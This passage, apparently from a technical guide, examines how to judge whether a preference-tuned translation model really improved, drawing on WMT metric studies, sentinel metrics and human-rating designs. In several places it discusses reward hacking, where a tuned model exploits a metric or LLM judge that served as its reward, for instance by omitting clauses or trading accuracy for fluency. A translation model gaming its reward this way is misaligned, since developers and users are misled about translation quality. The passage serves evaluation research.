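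The organisers first checked whether SPA had caused the surprising result. SPA requires a score for each segment, and averaging these scores is not the proper way to compute BLEU or chrF for a whole system. They repeated the comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which uses the proper system scores, and the results hardly changed. chrF scored 0.783 and COMET-22 scored 0.701.

They then removed the translation systems that might have used metrics in training, leaving mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF stayed almost the same, so COMET-22's deficit shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. CometKiwi rose by only 0.025 and remained far behind chrF, so it had some other problem as well. Many of the removed systems were also small, specialised models, so metric tuning may not account for the whole rise.

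Lavie and colleagues conclude that developers should not compare versions of a system with any metric used in training it. The organisers of the translation task had similarly warned that August, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, that their automatic scores might favour systems that used quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their outputs.

The organisers offer several other possible explanations for the surprising result. They had chosen difficult source texts. The segments were whole paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them. The test covered 16 language pairs, compared with three the year before, and translation quality varied more among them. The organisers did not test these explanations separately, and they call for further analysis.

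Two features of the test's design, which the organisers do not list, may also have contributed. People rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This may have made differences in chrF more informative than on a random sample. The organisers also used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate. A poor system could pass this filter if the metrics overrated it, and would then lower those metrics' measured agreement with people. However, LLM judges were also part of the filter and still did well.

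Reference quality mattered too. In five language pairs, the human reference translation alone ranked first with human raters, while in the other three it ranked in the middle. chrF's SPA was 0.152 lower in the three pairs with weaker references. COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower, and that of several small LLM judges given no reference was more than 0.15 higher. With so few language pairs, other differences between them could explain part of this.

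Lavie and colleagues' threshold for a difference that human ratings would probably confirm is 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 0.048 for CometKiwi. Differences in COMET-22 scores usually become statistically significant at about a quarter of that threshold, and differences in CometKiwi scores at 0.0046, about a tenth of it. A significant gain on CometKiwi may therefore still be much smaller than one people would notice.

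### The 2026 results

LLM judges led again in 2026, and chrF again ranked systems better than the older learned metrics. *Hy-MT3* quotes the figures for eight language pairs from that year's findings paper. The table also gives results for the same measures on earlier WMT data. Shayegh and colleagues computed the 2023 and 2024 figures by averaging over five sets of MQM ratings.

| | SPA, 2023–24 | SPA, 2025 | SPA, 2026 | PDP, 2026 |
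|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.731 | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.847 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

chrF is a fixed formula, and COMET-22 and CometKiwi are models that their developers released in 2022. None of them improved or got worse between these tests. The changes in their scores come from the systems, texts, languages, references and human ratings. On the older data, CometKiwi ranked systems better than chrF by 0.07. A year later it trailed by 0.26.

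In 2026, the judges also led on single translations, where they had done poorly the year before. Better models are one likely reason, but WMT had also replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with PDP, which does not count a tie as a complete error, so the two years' results for single translations are not comparable.

The references may have helped chrF. WMT planned to use post-edited or automatically selected machine translations as references, so a translation that resembles one may also resemble a strong system's output. The effect may be small, since the study that built these references found that chrF ranked 30 systems about equally well with them and with human ones. The eight language pairs also included Icelandic, Estonian and Northern Sámi, where systems probably vary a great deal and are therefore easier to rank.

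Tencent's team quotes these figures to promote its own judge, which scored 0.744 on PDP and 0.920 on SPA. That judge runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it beats the same model in the organisers' simpler set-up by only 0.008 on PDP. Tencent also published its result after the official results came out, whereas the other entrants had submitted their scores beforehand.

A measure that agrees closely with people when ranking systems still makes many mistakes on single sentences. Tencent's team had its judge and ten annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English sources. Experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to set a standard. The judge, using two other models, agreed with this standard on the better translation in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, although the standard was built from their own scores. An SPA of 0.92 therefore doesn't make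 a judge reliable enough to decide whether a single translation improved.

A developer may not need the largest models to evaluate translations. Machine Translate's conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. With one prompt, these models produce a score, marked errors and suggested corrections, and their system rankings agree with people's better than those of traditional neural metrics do. A developer who keeps a copy of an open model can also use the same version before and after a tuning run, so the scores remain comparable.

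### What sentinel metrics expose

A sentinel metric is one that researchers deliberately deprive of information it needs to judge a translation. If it still agrees well with people, the test rewards something other than the ability to judge translations. WMT25 included two. Sentinel-src uses only the source to predict how well systems in general will translate it. Sentinel-cand uses only the translation, so it can detect clumsy wording but can't check whether the meaning is right.

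Sentinel-src gives all translations of a source the same score, so it cannot rank systems. Its SPA was 0.509, which confirms that an SPA around 0.5 carries no information. CometKiwi, which uses both the source and the translation, reached only 0.526.

Sentinel-cand did better than CometKiwi, with an SPA of 0.572. When the organisers removed the metric-tuned systems, its SPA rose to 0.684, the largest gain of any measure in the comparison. Those systems may have learned to write text that looks good when read without its source, which sentinel-cand then scored too highly. On single translations, sentinel-cand had an accuracy of 0.494, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi.

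Lavie and colleagues are satisfied that both sentinels ranked low overall, but a measure that never sees the source should lose clearly to one that does. Fluent translations from ordinary systems also tend to be accurate, so a metric can agree with people without checking the meaning. Preference tuning can make translations more fluent without making them more accurate. In the Amazon experiment, translators judged the output far more fluent but slightly less accurate, and a measure that relied on fluency would have shown only the improvement.

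How well sentinels score depends on the statistic. On the WMT24 English-to-German data, sentinel-src ranked 13th of 26 metrics by Pearson correlation over all single translations, because it had learned which sources are hard. PDP compares only translations of the same source, so sentinel-src scored zero. Sentinel-cand ranked 6th by tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th by PDP.

Developers can turn their own judge into a sentinel by running it once as usual and once without the source and any reference, then comparing how strongly it prefers the tuned model in each run. If the preference is equally strong without them, the judge may be responding to style alone. The verdict could still be right, because the text may have become more fluent, but it gives little evidence about accuracy.

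### Adequacy against fluency

The mix of systems can also favour metrics that are more sensitive to one kind of error. Shayegh and colleagues divided MQM errors into adequacy errors, which change or lose the source's meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. In the five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024, the adequacy and fluency scores disagreed about which system was better in 26 to 33% of pairs. A metric that gives one score can agree with only one of them in such a pair. The full MQM score agreed with adequacy in 86% of these pairs.

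This happens because the full score is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency scores, so whichever varies more between systems decides most rankings. On average, the variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Part of this imbalance arises because the people who designed MQM and the annotators who apply it judge changes of meaning to be more serious than fluency errors. The rest depends on which systems take part. If all of them are fluent but some mistranslate, adequacy decides the ranking, and the metrics that focus on adequacy look best.

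To see how much the choice of systems matters, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the real translations. For each source, one artificial system received the most adequate translation, the next the second most adequate, and so on. They built a second set the same way, ranking by fluency. In a pool of both sets, the systems differed about as clearly in fluency as in adequacy. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of some of their 13 metrics in both pools, with ranks in brackets. The retrained MetricX learned only from MQM ratings.

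| | Sides with adequacy in disputed pairs | Accuracy, real systems | Accuracy, artificial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 78% | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| Retrained MetricX | 58% | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 0.850 (8th) | 0.800 (8th) |
| chrF | 71% | 0.739 (10th) | 0.722 (11th) |
| Predictability under Gemma 3 | 38% | 0.701 (12th) | 0.652 (13th) |

The percentages in the first column come from the real systems. Although neither metric had changed, CometKiwi-XXL, which leans most towards adequacy, fell from first place to seventh, and the more balanced MetricX rose from seventh to third.

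A year later, the lead researcher of that study rejected its remedy. Shayegh and Kazemi argue that the artificial systems do not represent real ones and therefore distort the comparison of metrics. They also see no neutral balance to restore, because nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like. Instead, they keep the real systems and give each a weight, so that the evaluator can choose the balance

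β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

Their method finds the system weights closest to equal that produce a chosen β. Each pair of systems then counts towards SPA in proportion to the product of their weights. With equal weights, β ranges between about 0.69 (English to German, 2024) and 0.88 (Chinese to English, 2023), calculated from the variances that Shayegh and colleagues published. Two WMT datasets can therefore favor rather different metrics even when all systems are weighted equally.

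Whether a metric should favour adequacy over fluency depends on its use. A publisher of medical leaflets has good reason to want this, while a subtitling company may want less of it. The weighting matters for tuned models because preference tuning can improve fluency while harming accuracy. It is then debatable whether the tuned or untuned model is better, and a metric's ranking of the two depends mostly on how it weights adequacy against fluency. Scoring adequacy and fluency separately shows both changes.

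A metric that favours adequacy when ranking systems may not preserve accuracy when used to select outputs. MetricX-24 favoured adequacy in 64% of disputed pairs. Yet when Kovacs and colleagues used MetricX to select translations of Chinese user reviews, the penalty for accuracy errors nearly doubled. Selecting from 128 candidates favours outputs that the metric overrates, and a comparison of ordinary systems may contain few such outputs.

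### Unfamiliar texts and languages

Lavie and colleagues note that learned metrics do worse in domains absent from their training data. The metrics also tend to give lower and less stable scores in languages with little data, partly because they have learned that translations into those languages are usually poor. A developer who translates game dialogue or legal contracts can't assume a metric which agrees with people on news will also agree with them on those texts.

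A tuned model's output may differ from the text a metric was trained on. COMET-22 was trained on ratings of WMT systems from 2017 to 2019 and on a further collection of rated translations. The rated systems were conventional translation models, whose typical mistakes included clumsy wording and mistranslated phrases. The ratings include few fluent paraphrases that leave out a clause. Newer metrics are trained on newer ratings, but a newly tuned model can still produce kinds of output that no annotator has rated.

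Differences between languages also make average scores misleading. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations whose quality the researchers controlled, in several languages. The metrics gave translations of the same quality different scores depending on the language, and averaging across languages produced results that disagreed with human judgment.

Suppose one point of human quality changes a metric by 0.010 in German and by 0.002 in Estonian. Tuning improves the German output by 5 points and makes the Estonian output 10 points worse. The metric rises by 0.050 in German and falls by 0.020 in Estonian, so its average rises by 0.015 even though average quality has fallen by 2.5 points. *XQ-MEval* proposes normalising the scores of each language before averaging. Reporting each language separately is simpler and shows which languages got worse.

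### From a pool of systems to one tuned model

All these statistics describe how well a measure did on a particular pool of systems, but a developer wants to know about one new system. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and only 19 involve any given system. A metric could be wrong about all 19, right about the rest, and still have a pairwise accuracy of 90%. A metric that always ranked a bad system first would produce a similar result. Automatic scores came close to doing this with Shy-hunyuan-MT in several language pairs, and any measure used as a reward carries the same risk.

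The developer is asking about only one pair of systems, the model before and after tuning. A published SPA can rule out measures that fail on ordinary systems, as CometKiwi did in 2025, but it can't show that a good measure is right about this pair, particularly if the tuning used that measure or a related one.

WMT's organisers publish their data and the program they use for meta-evaluation, so developers can test a measure under conditions closer to their own. They can keep only the relevant language pair and the systems close in quality to their own, then compute agreement with and without the systems that used metrics in training. A large difference, like COMET-22's 0.061, is a reason to distrust the measure for a system tuned in a similar way. A small pool of systems makes the result noisy, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

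A measure with an unknown bias can still be useful when people rate some of the segments. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) connects this use, called prediction-powered evaluation, with the choice of metric. In the simplest form of the method, the developer scores both checkpoints with the metric on thousands of segments and has people rate a few hundred of them. The estimated human gain is the metric's average gain on all segments plus a correction, which is the human gain minus the metric's gain, averaged over the rated segments. If the metric overrates the tuned model by 3 points, the correction removes those 3 points on average, as long as the rated segments are a random sample.

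The metric then makes the estimate more precise instead of deciding the verdict. Let ρ be the correlation, across segments, between the gain in human ratings and the gain in the metric. If the developer scales the metric's gains optimally and has many unrated segments, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what the human ratings alone would give. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of ratings needed by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. The developer can estimate ρ from the tuned model's first hundred or so rated segments, and then calculate how many more ratings the comparison needs.

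## Settling the question with human evaluation

Published agreement scores describe other systems, so a developer who wants to know whether one tuned model improved has to ask people to rate its output. A good study can show whether the text got better or only scored higher because of a biased judge or an exploited reward. It can also be inconclusive, because people disagree widely about individual translations and the true gain may be small.

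### Outputs, raters and questions

The study should use the same three versions as the blind rating of the references: the model's translation before preference tuning, its translation afterwards, and the reference. The best raters are again professional translators who read the source. The order of the versions should change between documents but stay fixed within each one, so that raters can notice when one version translates a term in two different ways. Nobody who wrote or edited the references should rate them. Even with the labels hidden, raters may recognize a version from added text, such as an opening "Here is the translation:". The developer can count such additions separately and remove them before rating starts.

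Raters mark the errors in each version, score it, and then say which version they prefer. Both the errors and the preference are needed because a preference alone doesn't show whether a translation won for its accuracy or its fluency, and an error count leaves out merits such as a well-chosen idiom. ESA records only the severity of each error, so a developer who uses it should also have each error labeled as a problem of accuracy or fluency.

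Omissions need special care because a missing clause leaves raters nothing to highlight in the translation, and a model that exploits its reward may learn to leave clauses out. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple measured how well WMT25 annotators agreed on where the errors were. The F1 score was 0.45 for marked errors in general but only 0.20 for missing text. Raters should therefore have a separate tag for missing text and instructions to check every clause, name and number against the source.

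Before collecting any ratings, the developer should set the smallest gain that matters and the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. Suppose that in 200 segments, 10 have a major accuracy error only in the tuned version and 4 have one only in the untuned version. The error rate has risen by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 6.6. The rise is not statistically significant, but the interval extends above 2 points, so a developer whose limit is 2 points has not shown that the tuned model meets it.

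### Choosing the segments

A random sample of the texts the model will translate in use gives an unbiased estimate of the average gain. WMT instead favors hard texts, because differences between strong systems are easier to see on them. Kocmi and colleagues used a model that predicts from the source alone how hard a text is to translate. In the news, speech and social media domains, they kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand. The gain on these hard texts may be larger or smaller than the gain on everyday texts.

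The number of documents matters as well as the number of segments. The 2025 English literary test had 85 segments, all from the first two chapters of one amateur story. If a model mistranslates a character's name, the same error can recur throughout, so these segments carry much less information than 85 segments from different texts.

A developer may want more ratings where the string metric and the judge disagree most. That is a good way to find out what happened, but the developer then has to weight the average by each group's share of all segments. Suppose 10% of the segments show strong disagreement, and people rate 100 of these and 100 of the rest. In their ratings, tuning lowered scores by 8 points in the first group and raised them by 2 in the second. A plain average over the 200 ratings gives a loss of 3 points, while the weighted average is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 2, a gain of 1 point.

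### One translation at a time or side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways of collecting ratings on news translations from WMT 2023. Professional translators marked MQM errors in one translation at a time, marked them in two translations side by side, or saw two translations and only chose the better one or called them about equal. The same three people rated each translation in every set-up. The researchers picked pairs of systems with similar scores on an automatic metric, as two checkpoints of one model often have.

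They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when raters tend to contradict each other.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (α), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (α), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
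| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Consistency on shared errors, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Consistency on shared errors, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |

The last two rows show how consistently annotators marked an error that occurred in both translations. When they saw one translation at a time, they often marked such an error in only one of the two, which created a false difference between the systems. Side-by-side marking removed much of this noise.

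Practice may explain part of the improvement. The annotators annotated single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024. Their consistency also rose across translations they never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. The researchers suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards in general, but another year of practice could have had the same effect.

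Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between translations without marking errors costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. All three methods ranked the systems the same way in nine of the ten pairs, but the method can affect how a reference compares with a model. For English to German, the human reference beat GPT-4 when annotators marked errors in one translation at a time (p = 0.04) and when they only chose between the two (p = 0.03). When they marked errors side by side, the two were almost level (p = 0.41).

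*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended side-by-side rating to more than two translations. Annotators mark errors and give scores as in ESA, but they see several translations of a whole document at once and score in steps of 5. Written descriptions explain the scale. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means the text needs only light proofreading. Annotators can return to earlier screens and change their answers.

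The team tested the protocol on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT25. Professional translators rated nine systems and a human translation. The table shows what changed with the number of translations on the screen.

| Translations per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per translated segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Average difference between two annotators, points | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
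| Average difference between one annotator's two scores, points | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Mean score of the human translation | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Rank of the human translation among ten | 5 | 4–5 | 3 | 3 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations per screen, which suits a study of two checkpoints and a reference. At the speeds in the table, one annotator would need about nine hours to rate three versions of 200 such segments together, or 13 hours to rate them one at a time. The lower disagreement with three translations is unlikely to be chance, but four did no better than two, so the best number is uncertain.

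Annotators marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations, although the researchers had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help them find it in another. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough marking. Song and colleagues, however, found that annotators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw them side by side. A developer can plant a few known errors to see whether annotators still catch them.

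Scores from different layouts are not comparable. Every system scored higher with two or more translations on screen than with one, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. The test had only 97 source segments, so the change in rank may be noise. Even so, a developer should keep the same layout throughout a study.

A stronger translation on the same screen had a small effect, lowering the other translations' scores by about half a point on average. If the two checkpoints' translations always appear with the reference, this could slightly exaggerate a real difference between the checkpoints.

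Clearer instructions also improved agreement between annotators when they saw only one translation per screen. In a smaller trial, two annotators' scores differed by an average of 13.4 points with the new guidelines, tutorial and scale, compared with 15.9 under standard ESA. With the new materials, annotators took 11% longer and marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8.

### How much people disagree

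Researchers often treat an α of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues calculated α for the WMT25 ESA scores, separately for each language pair and domain, and nearly all the values fell below that threshold. Agreement was very low for English to Maasai. Almaghout and colleagues caution that the threshold may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

High agreement can also be misleading. The correlation of 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, compared with 0.23 for English to Chinese, is weak evidence of how well annotators agreed on translations in the right variety of Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and that annotators consistently gave these a score of zero. The four language models in the study gave the same outputs high scores, despite instructions to give zero for the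 wrong variety.

When the ten annotators in *Hy-MT3* scored the same translation out of 100, the standard deviation of their scores averaged 15.57 points. If the scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen annotators would differ by about 17.6 points on average, close to the 17 to 20 points in the Contrastive ESA study.

*Hy-MT3* contrasts this spread of 15.57 points among ten people with 3.31 points for Tencent's own judge, and concludes that the judge is far more consistent than people. Tencent's team was validating a judge that it also uses to evaluate its own models. The 3.31 is the spread among ten runs of that same judge, which averages the scores of two language models, so a fairer comparison is with one person who scores the same translation twice. In the larger Contrastive ESA test, a person's two scores differed by 8 to 14 points on average, so the judge is probably still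 more consistent than people are. That doesn't make it accurate, because a judge that overrates the tuned model by 5 points will do so in every run.

Averaging over many segments makes noise of this size manageable. Suppose different people score the two versions of each segment, with a standard deviation of 15.57 points. Over 200 segments, their disagreement alone creates an interval of about 3 points on either side of the estimated gain. If the same person scores both versions, that person's general harshness cancels out and the interval narrows.

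To plan the study, a developer can use a small pilot to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the gain across segments. Detecting a true average gain of δ with 80% probability takes about (2.8σ/δ)² segments, if they are independent. With σ = 20, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 125 segments, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 780.

For a fixed number of ratings, rating more segments once is usually better than rating fewer segments several times. Repeated ratings reduce only the noise from the raters, while new segments also reduce the noise from the texts. Some segments should still get two ratings, to show how much the raters disagree. The developer also needs several raters, because one person's taste for the tuned style would affect every rating they give.

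An automatic judge can help find careless ratings. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found almost no agreement between two rounds of human annotation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores agreed much better with one round than with the other. They suggest that such a pattern can flag a problematic round for inspection. A developer should not discard raters just because they disagree with the judge, since the study is meant to test the judge. Another expert can check the disputed ratings without seeing the judge's scores.

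The same problem arises when annotators correct errors that a model has already marked. Almaghout and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method reduced the annotation budget by 24%. This method is useful for routine evaluation, but the model's suggestions could introduce its biases into the ratings meant to check for them.

### Correcting a cheap judge with human ratings

Prediction-powered evaluation, the correction method from the previous section, can change the assessment of a tuned model. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 segments from both checkpoints, and its average score is 6.0 points higher after tuning. On 200 other segments, the judge's scores rise by 6.5 points but human ratings rise by only 1.5. The judge therefore overstated the gain on those 200 segments by 5.0 points. Subtracting this from the original 6.0-point gain gives a corrected gain of 1.0 point.

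The uncertainty has two sources. Let the judge's gains have a standard deviation of 25 across segments, and let the difference between the human and the judge's gain have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is

√(25²/2000 + 20²/200) = √(0.31 + 2.00) ≈ 1.52

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −2 to 4. It includes zero, so the study has not established an improvement. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 rated segments, so running the judge on 20,000 segments instead of 2,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

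This calculation gives the judge full weight, which can be worse than ignoring it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses a weight λ:

estimated gain = λ · (judge's mean gain on the unrated segments) + mean of (human gain − λ · judge's gain) on the rated segments

For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(human gain, judge's gain) / [(1 + L/U) · Var(judge's gain)]

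where L is the number of rated segments and U the number of unrated ones. In the example, suppose the human gains also have a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between human and judge must then be 0.625, and the best λ is 0.45.

| | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.0 | 4.9 to 7.1 |
| People alone | 1.5 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| Both, judge at full weight | 1.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 |
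| Both, λ = 0.45 | 1.3 | −1.0 to 3.5 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval lies entirely above every interval that uses human ratings. Adding the judge at full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. Adding it at the best weight makes the estimate more precise, but the interval still includes zero. If the true gain were 1.3 points, the developer would need about 1,400 rated segments with the judge, or about 1,900 without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

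A correlation of 0.625 is optimistic. The study calculated how many human ratings each metric would save on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, averaged over pairs of systems. The best metric on each dataset would save from 9% (COMET-22, Chinese to English) to 19% (CometKiwi, English to Chinese), and BLEU would save 0.3% to 4%. GEMBA, a set of prompts for using language models as judges, would save 6% to 9% on the three datasets that included it. The stronger judges of 2026 may save more.

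The metric that ranks systems best does not always save the most ratings. On the 2022 English-to-German data, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy of 31 metrics but came tenth for ratings saved. CometKiwi saved the most ratings for English to Chinese but only 2.5% for Czech to Ukrainian.

The main benefit of adding human ratings is protection against a biased judge. When the researchers used GEMBA's scores alone, their 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined the scores with human ratings, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

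With few rated segments, the usual formula gives an interval that is too narrow. In simulations with 20 rated segments, a test meant to report a false gain 5% of the time did so up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test, which reverses the signs of the human and metric differences together on randomly chosen segments, stayed close to 5%. Using different segments for each system, instead of the same ones, raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

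The correction treats the average human rating as the truth, so it cannot remove a bias that the raters share. It also applies only to the checkpoint that people rated. After another round of tuning, the judge may overrate the new outputs by a different amount, so the developer needs a new sample of human ratings.

### Reading the results together

The table below covers cases where overlap fell and a judge initially preferred the tuned model. The learned metric must not have been used in training and should have as little in common with the reward as possible. The judge column shows the verdict after controlling for length. "More" or "fewer" errors means a difference larger than the uncertainty, with major errors weighted more heavily than minor ones.

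Expert error counts can show that a judge is wrong but not why. If the judge or a related metric supplied the reward, and the errors it misses became more common during training, the model probably learned to exploit the reward. If neither was used in training, a bias in the judge is the more likely explanation.

| String metric | Unrelated learned metric | Length-controlled judge | Expert error count | Reading |
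|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, but recovers with a paraphrased reference | Rises | Prefers tuned | Fewer | The text improved in different words |
| Falls | Falls | Prefers tuned | Fewer | The text probably improved, and the learned metric may not suit the new style |
| Falls | Unchanged | No preference | Unchanged | The judge had favoured length, and the new wording did little harm |
| Falls | Falls | No preference | More | Tuning made the text worse, and length had misled the judge |
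| Falls | Falls | Prefers tuned | More | The judge is biased, or the model exploited a reward related to it |
| Falls | Rises | Prefers tuned | More | The metric and the judge miss the same errors, and reward hacking is likely if the reward misses them too |
| Falls | Rises | Prefers tuned | Unchanged | Ambiguous: the style improved, or the metric and judge share a bias; blind expert preferences can help to decide |
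| Falls | Rises | Prefers tuned | Fewer fluency errors, more accuracy errors | Ambiguous: the better model depends on how much accuracy matters in use |
| Falls | Any result | Any result | Too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous: the developer needs more rated segments |
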